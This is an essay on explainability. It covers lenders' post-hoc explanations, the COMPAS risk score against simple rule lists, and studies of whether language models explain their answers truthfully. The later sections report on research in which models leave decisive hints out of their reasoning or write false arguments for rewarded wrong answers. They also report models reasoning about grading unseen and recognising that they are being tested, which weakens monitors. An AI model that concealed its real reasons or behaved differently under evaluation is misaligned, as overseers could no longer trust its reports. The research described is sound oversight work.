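*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues, argues that post-hoc explanations work well enough when an engineer uses them to find faults in her own model, since she has no reason to deceive herself, but fail when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. A refused loan applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the lender wants to avoid a dispute. The lender chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. For a complex model, many defensible combinations of these choices give different reasons, so the lender can pick the most convenient explanation without stating anything false. The applicant can't prove that another explanation is more correct, because often no single correct one exists.

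The loan example supports them even without a complex model, since a one-line formula using three facts produced two lawful notices with different main reasons.

The law could take these choices away from lenders. The CFPB could require every lender to use the same comparison group, or to report the results for both groups described in the CFPB's commentary. The reasons would still be a simplification, but lenders couldn't select them to suit themselves. This would work well for simple scorecards. For complex models, the regulator would also have to specify the explanation method and many of its settings, and update these rules as the methods changed.

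Regulators could also check explanations against the model. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this justifies post-hoc explanations, because an inspector with full access to the model can test it directly and doesn't need the lender's account of it. They are right about the inspector, but the applicant still needs a short statement of reasons, and the inspector could check whether the lender's statements are accurate. The more practical difficulty in the United States is that the CFPB has chosen to do less enforcement.

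Lenders' and applicants' interests also overlap somewhat. A lender earns money from loans, so it gains if a refused applicant pays down her debts and comes back. This gives it a reason to send her useful advice, at least when the true reason for the refusal wouldn't embarrass the lender. But the applicants who most need an accurate explanation are those who were refused for a reason the lender would be embarrassed to admit.

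An applicant can test a counterfactual explanation, which she cannot do with Shapley values. If the lender tells her that a debt ratio of 30 would have been enough, she can reduce her debts to that level, apply again and see whether she gets the loan. The test is slow, and the lender may have changed its model by then, unless the law obliges it to honour what it told her. Still, the test could show that the lender's statement was false, which is almost never possible when the lender only lists "debt ratio" as a reason.

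A lender with a simple formula could go further and give her the whole calculation, as in the 555-point example, so she could work out the effect of any change herself. How much accuracy a lender would lose by using such a simple model is a separate question.

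## A secret score in criminal sentencing and a simple rule of similar accuracy

Some of the best evidence on how much accuracy a simple model costs comes from American criminal justice, where officials want to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Many of them use COMPAS, a commercial risk score that the company Northpointe, now called Equivant, launched in 1998. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

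Staff fill in 137 questions from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Some questions are about past arrests, and others are about whether a parent ever went to prison or how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe treats the software's weighting of the answers as a trade secret.

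### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

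Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, because the score described groups of people instead of him, and because it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. The sentencing judge had seen the same report and had no other information about the scores.

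This answers only part of his complaint. The report listed 12 arrests, and if the true number had been 10, Loomis could have said so. But he couldn't tell whether two fewer arrests would have changed his score, or whether the formula gave arrests a sensible weight. The judge knew no more than he did, which isn't very reassuring. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that being male counted against him, while the state said the software only compared him with other men. The court thought that using sex made the predictions more accurate in either case.

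The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score now has to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
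- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

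A judge who reads these warnings learns to doubt the score but not how much to discount it. Loomis's sentence stood largely because the trial judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

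### A secret formula is not the same as a complex one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds of black box: a model too complicated for anyone to follow, and a model whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, puts COMPAS in the second group. Experts designed it by hand, and Northpointe's documentation even gives the general form of the score for violent reoffending:

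score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subtotals from the questionnaire. Northpointe withholds the weights and how it calculates the subtotals. If it published both, and the documentation is right, a defence lawyer could recalculate a client's score in a spreadsheet. The language model Olmo is fully open, but its outputs are still hard to explain. A law that requires disclosure could therefore make COMPAS scores explainable, but it would do much less to explain a neural network's outputs.

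Secrecy also muddled the best-known dispute about COMPAS. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. It claimed that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as likely to reoffend than white defendants, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as low risk. Anyone can check this from the scores and the later criminal records. ProPublica also claimed that black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. To test this second claim, it had to guess how the formula treated age, and it sorted people into three broad age groups.

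Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct the formula. They concluded that the score falls steeply with age among young adults and more gently after that. After they subtracted this effect, adding race hardly improved their predictions of the rest of the score. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so adjusting for age too crudely could have made an effect of age look like an effect of race.

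But the reconstruction is partly guesswork. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drugs, and they concede that outsiders can't verify their hypotheses. Their age curve contradicts Northpointe's documentation, which describes a straight line. They also found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible violence score, including one with 22 arrests, but couldn't tell whether these scores were mistakes. Northpointe, which disputed ProPublica's findings, could have settled the second claim by publishing the formula, but not the first, which concerns errors that people can count without knowing what caused them.

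The questionnaire's length also makes mistakes more likely. If COMPAS needs 130 answers and staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

### Three rules instead of 137 questions

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of past convictions. In the same study, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and fitted a formula that used five facts.

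Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took a different approach. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules with the smallest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The researchers set λ, the penalty for length, at 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 mistakes among the 6,217 people in the training data. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result that any continuation of an unfinished list could reach. If a finished list has already done better, CORELS discards the unfinished one and all its continuations. When no candidates remain, they have proof that no other list of this kind does better on the training data.

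All three groups used the Broward County data:

| Study | COMPAS | Simple model | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | About 65% correct | Two facts: slightly better than COMPAS | 62% |
| Angelino and colleagues | 66.0% | Three or four rules: 66.5% | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues | 65% | Five facts: 68% | 64% |

Chicago Booth reports the figures in the first row. This is the shorter of the two typical lists that CORELS found:

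1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the prediction is a new charge. He can see that the prediction would change on his next birthday, or if one of the two offences turned out to be somebody else's. Loomis had no way to work out what would change his score.

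The list also makes an oddity easy to spot. It predicts no new charge for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences, but predicts one for a 22-year-old woman with two. A lawyer could quickly find this difference, which is hard to defend. A similar quirk in COMPAS might go unnoticed for years.

None of these methods is very accurate. COMPAS and the rule list are each wrong for about one person in three. About 46% of the people in the data that Angelino and colleagues used faced a new charge, so predicting that nobody would face one would be right about 54% of the time.

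The comparison is also slightly unfair to COMPAS, because the researchers reduced its ten levels to a yes or no, and a judge may want to distinguish a moderate risk from an extreme one. Simple models can also make this distinction. Rudin gives an example with five lines of points, for facts such as age and prior arrests, whose total corresponds to an estimated risk between 11.9% and 95.3%.

Lin and colleagues found a better reason to collect more information. Using records from two other states, they added ten facts on subjects such as work, education and drug use. Their yes-or-no predictions hardly improved, but their model became better at ranking people by risk, which matters to an agency that can supervise only some of them closely. This result supports longer questionnaires, but not secret or complex models, because they used logistic regression, the same type of formula as the three-fact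 loan model.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be a copy of it and make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its reader doesn't know which. Her argument is convincing for simplified copies of a whole model, but less so for a single decision, which a bank can sometimes explain truthfully without reproducing its model.

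Her argument about combining a score with other information seems stronger. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to do so separately. A judge who doesn't know this might assume that the score already covers it, whereas anyone who reads the three rules can see that they leave it out.

Rudin also points out that a company can profit from a secret model without suffering the consequences when a mistake keeps somebody in prison. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This looks easier to enforce, because regulators wouldn't have to decide whether accuracies of 66.0% and 66.5% are equal. But a seller has little reason to search hard for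 a simple alternative to its own product. Researchers found one for COMPAS only because ProPublica had published the Broward County data.

### Where simple models are accurate enough

The proposal depends on how often simple models match complex ones. Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data that comes as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or debt. Rudin's explanation, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He still thought that the most accurate models had to be complex, but Rudin replies that if there are very many good models, some of them are probably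 simple.

Many good models tend to exist when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded facts end up differently. Suppose two men are both 22 with two prior offences, and only one reoffends. No formula based on those facts can be right about both, so a more complex formula would add little accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than a simple formula, and engineers who could read the formula helped her team correct the data. In 2001, a researcher at Fair Isaac, the credit scoring company, told Breiman that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

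The argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one for every table. Rudin also has a stake in it because she co-authored CORELS. On reoffending, at least, Dressel and Farid, as well as Lin and colleagues, reached similar results independently of her.

Rudin accepts that neural networks are far ahead for images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. This explains images better than language, where the next word is often uncertain. Her earlier paper's condition that each input should mean something by itself helps explain both cases. "Three prior offences" is informative on its own, but a single pixel or word fragment usually isn't. Rudin thinks engineers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody has a short list of rules that could replace ChatGPT, so her proposal is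 realistic for sentencing and probably for credit, but not for general-purpose models.

### A readable rule can still be unfair

The CORELS rules produce nearly the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues report that black defendants in the data had an average of 4.4 past crimes and white defendants 2.6. Rules based on youth and past offences will therefore wrongly label more black defendants as likely to reoffend, even though the rules never mention race. The data also records new charges instead of new crimes. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, both the past offences and the new charges will partly reflect the closer policing. The researchers claim that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it, but they don't claim that their own rules are fair.

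Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is within a small margin of a good model's. *VAR* (2025) notes that software can now list the complete set for some simple types of model, including decision trees. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) reports that models in such a set can differ considerably in fairness and in how well they protect privacy. An agency could therefore compare them and choose a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy.

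Using only age and prior offences, CORELS produced a list that predicted a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. Unlike the earlier list, it doesn't predict a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no record. The Wisconsin court had accepted sex as a factor because it made predictions more accurate, but in Broward County a rule without it did about as well.

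## Whether language models explain their own answers truthfully

Users can ask a chatbot for its reasons, which defendants can't do with COMPAS. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers had also traced the network's internal calculation and found no step that corresponded to carrying.

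A model produces an explanation the same way it produces an answer, by generating one likely fragment of text after another. If asked how it added two numbers, it is likely to describe carrying the one, because most of the many school explanations of addition in its training data do, even if it calculated the sum differently. The people who rate its replies in later rounds of training can judge whether an explanation is clear and plausible, but they can't see the calculation it is supposed to describe. Ordinary training therefore teaches a model to explain itself plausibly but does little to make those explanations accurate.

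A model's explanation of its answer could still be accurate, because the model can draw on intermediate results from a moment earlier as it writes the explanation. Anthropic's interpretability researchers tested this by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model's layers and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The team's publication page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists the October 2025 result as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But the best model detected and named the inserted concept only about one time in five, far too rarely for someone who needs the reason for a particular answer.

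### Planting a hint

Researchers can check a model's explanation without looking inside the network by asking the same question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, and the hint pointed to C, the hint very probably caused the change. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint has then left out the decisive reason for the answer.

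Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put worked examples before the question and made (A) the correct option in every example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

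Those models wrote a few sentences of reasoning when a user asked for it. Since late 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before every answer. If that text were faithful, anyone could read a model's reasons directly. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes running the hint test on two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Others were troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

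| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint, average of all types | 25% | 39% |
| Mentioned the hint, group including "unauthorised access" | 41% | 19% |

The percentages cover only cases in which the model used the hint. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

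Anthropic then tried to improve the figures by training Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, where it would have to rely more on its written reasoning. The rate at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another (relative to where each had started), but it levelled off at 28% and 20% despite further training. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint recommended. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Often they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

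The problem also occurs without planted hints, which Anthropic concedes are artificial. A researcher can ask a model whether one film came out before another and then, separately, ask the same question with the films swapped. If the model answers "yes" both times, with a different argument each time, it can't have based both answers on the release dates. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses such contradictions as evidence, and reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so.

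### Twelve open-weight models in 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, most of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which recommended the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs (29%). Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint. As a cross-check, Young also searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

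| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (Claude's judgement) | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (second method) | Final answer mentions the hint (keyword search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (Ai2) | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
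| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

The average across all 12 models was 69.7%, much higher than for the two models of 2025, but part of that improvement comes from the method. R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more lenient judge explain the gap. The two methods' scores for Qwen also differed by 30 points on the same text, partly because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. These rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but it would be a mistake to write one into law as a pass mark.

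How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and an expert's opinion in 53.9%. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Ordinary users unintentionally give the two kinds of hint that models acknowledged least, by stating an opinion or referring to an earlier answer. Young found that a model's size was almost unrelated to how often it acknowledged hints.

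The last column of the table matters most to the public. A keyword count across the 12 models found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer did so in only 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary and leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a person who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. For many of the newest commercial models, users and outside researchers see at most a summary of the chain of thought, so they can't measure how faithful the full text is.

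Anthropic's newer models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong, so the hint test remains usable. Anthropic stopped relying on the test in 2025 because it thought these models hardly followed hints any more.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

One good reply to these results is that leaving something out is different from saying something false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to examine option C first, and the model then finds an argument for C and relies on it. The written argument is incomplete, but it did help to produce the answer. No short explanation lists every cause, and American lenders only have to give the principal reasons for a refusal. But a hint that moved the model from one answer to another should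 count as a principal reason, so this reply excuses some omissions but not the typical one.

The other reply is that the questions were too easy. Without writing anything down, a model can choose C because a professor recommended it, but it can't do a long calculation. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in a row before it has to produce the next fragment of text. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back as input, so the text becomes part of the calculation. Anthropic said of its own study that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

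In August 2025, METR tested the idea with hints difficult enough that a model had to work something out before it could use them. The models almost always showed this work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to follow how a model solved a hard problem. It helps less in explaining a refused loan, because prejudice against a postcode requires no calculation.

Researchers can also check whether a model needs its written reasoning by altering it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model reaches the same answer after someone puts a wrong number in its argument, it wasn't using the argument. Models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning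 on most of the tasks, presumably because they could solve more of the problem without writing out the steps.

Training can make models' explanations more or less truthful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models were much more reliable than GPT-4o and other non-reasoning models at describing the cues that influenced their answers. It also found evidence that using reward models to imitate human raters during training makes replies less faithful, which fits the suspicion that raters reward what sounds right.

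Hard problems offer less protection as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about how a test would be graded without writing this down. Written reasoning was a more reliable guide to the models of early 2025 than the hint test suggested, though it may be less reliable for the models of 2027.

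### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic found the mismatch in the addition example by looking inside the network. The company published the example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in March 2025, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method.

At each layer, the network's state is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so examining units one at a time is of little use. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce what the first one's layers compute, with a penalty that allowed only a few of its units to be active at once. This pushes each of these units, which the researchers call features, to specialise. To label a feature, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what the passages share. One feature might respond to numbers ending in 6, and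 another to the state of Texas.

To link the features, the researchers substitute them for the corresponding parts of the original network, creating a "replacement model" that is easier to follow. They run it on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a feature is active at strength 2 and the connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature. The researchers then discard the weak links and draw the rest as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

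For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes that ran side by side:

- On one route, features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" led to a feature for sums of about 92.
- On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Claude's network estimated the size of the sum, about 92, and at the same time worked out that its last digit was 5. The last layers combined the two results to produce 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. A person who carries the one works from right to left and has to add the ones before the tens.

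The graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model and the original may work differently. The researchers therefore test it by weakening or swapping a group of features in the original network and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In the clearest case, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, and OLMoTrace's matches between an answer and the training data lack evidence of this kind.

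Claude may not have been lying when it said it carried the one. It learned to add by predicting the results of sums and learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in training connected the two skills. The mismatch also applies only to an answer given immediately. If Claude had written the sum out column by column, it could have reached 95 through those steps.

Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles, like the hours on a clock face. The model uses the same mechanism to find the month six months after August. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation established for one model holds for another, even for primary school arithmetic.

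Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graph covers only part of the calculation, and a person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Today's models produce chains of thought that run to thousands of words.

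### Turning internal activity into text

Newer methods translate activations directly into sentences, without a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

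The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. A false detail can remain if it doesn't worsen the reconstruction, so the evidence for the method has to come from separate checks. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation. The researchers also confirmed individual findings with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompt.

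The most convincing check of the descriptions used a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, so they knew the right answer. AI agents that used the descriptions to investigate the model did better than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without seeing its training data. Anthropic used the same method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, though its written text didn't mention this.

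Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at a given layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps a model uses, such as Texas in the Dallas question. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

All these readouts can correctly report what a model represented, such as an applicant's postcode, without showing that it affected the decision. Anthropic tries to address this with a scale from 1 to 10. An investigator reviews a transcript using interpretability tools, and a judge gives it 6 or more only if the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice. By this measure, Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, up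 from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't estimate how this changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. It is a fair objection. "Connected to a choice" is the judge's reading of the evidence. To show that the state caused the choice, researchers would have to remove it and run the test again, as they did with Texas.

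### Away from complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities over the previous year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account had proved difficult, while translating models' internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

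Lindsey's other reasons are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need another way to see it. Anthropic also needs to investigate what led to several incidents in which AI systems did things their developers didn't want, and to explain this to the public. An investigator can answer some questions about particular incidents without understanding the whole network.

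Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where researchers can measure their progress. Two of the leading groups have therefore lowered the same ambition without giving up on the field.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that networks are far easier to understand than the field believed, and that researchers can now understand most individual units in models with up to trillions of weights. His main evidence is an old image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working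 hypothesis. If he is right, labelling the parts of a model will become much easier. An applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her application would still need somebody to find out which parts mattered in her case.

### What policy has asked for, and what a legal duty could rest on

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his warning that developers' "lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." He wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a goal that Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, still lists as Anthropic's target. He asked governments for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, and for export controls on chips to give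 the research more time. He also mentioned that the law keeps opaque models out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions, where lenders must give reasons.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output. It adds that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a research programme on interpretability, and that the national AI research strategy include the subject. It calls for research funding and events where academics test AI systems, but doesn't propose requiring anyone to explain an output.

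That restraint matches the state of the research. If a bank replaced its loan formula with a language model that read and decided each application, both EU and American law would require any reasons the bank gave a refused applicant to be the actual reasons for the refusal.

A letter giving the applicant the model's own reasons would be cheap and pleasant to read, but the bank couldn't honestly certify that it was accurate without a separate check. In Young's tests, a decisive influence went unacknowledged in the reasoning about three times in ten, and in the final answer far more often. Those rates come from quizzes and may differ for loans, but the bank would have no grounds to assume they would be lower.

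Attribution graphs would come closer to meeting the law's requirements, but producing one for every refusal would be impractical. If the bank refused 10,000 people a month and each graph took two hours, it would need about 125 full-time analysts. At the 2025 success rate, they would have nothing satisfactory to report for 7,500 of the applicants. Text readouts are faster, but they show what the model represented without establishing what decided the case. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about tools for monitoring AI systems in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that many of the techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

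The bank can explain its decision better by using the method of the hint test. Researchers learn whether a hint mattered by comparing the model's answers with and without it, and the bank can likewise change details in an applicant's file and compare the results. Suppose the model refuses her in 19 of 20 runs, in 2 of 20 when the bank deletes her missed payments, and in 18 of 20 when it changes her postcode. The bank can then truthfully tell her that the missed payments decided the matter and that the postcode made little or no difference. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it holds regardless of how the model explains its own answer.

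A legal duty to explain could rest on such tests today, at least for decisions based on a file of separate facts. The tests reveal only the effects of facts that someone chooses to vary, so a regulator should specify which facts a bank has to test. Some facts can also matter only in combination, and testing combinations quickly increases the number of runs. Open-ended answers, such as a chatbot's advice about a lawsuit, often have no list of facts to vary, and no developer can yet reliably meet a duty to give the true reasons for them.

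The bank would also have to keep the file and the exact version of the model. If it rents the model from a developer who has since replaced it, nobody can run the refused application again.

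## Experiments on whether transparency and explanations improve trust

Researchers can test whether transparency and explanations increase trust, as governments hope, but an increase isn't necessarily good. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues against pursuing more trust for its own sake. Her example is Bernie Madoff, the financier who defrauded investors of billions of dollars over almost two decades, and whose clients would have been better off trusting him less. O'Neill wants people to place both trust and mistrust well, which requires them to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. She doesn't think transparency is enough for this, because people with little time or knowledge often struggle to find, understand or assess published information.

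*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) offers a definition of trust that researchers can test. A person trusts a model to do something specific if she believes it can do it and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted if it comes from the model's ability, which means it would change if somebody made the model better or worse. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional would trust it just as much if an engineer damaged the model and left the screens alone, so her trust is unwarranted even while the tool works well. Experimenters can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the model's quality and measuring it again.

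How often people accept a model's answers doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects an answer ends up right only if it was one of the 20 wrong ones.

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Explanations that expose errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 70 | 78 | 78 |
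| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Answers followed in total | 80 | 96 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 | 78 + 18 = 96 |

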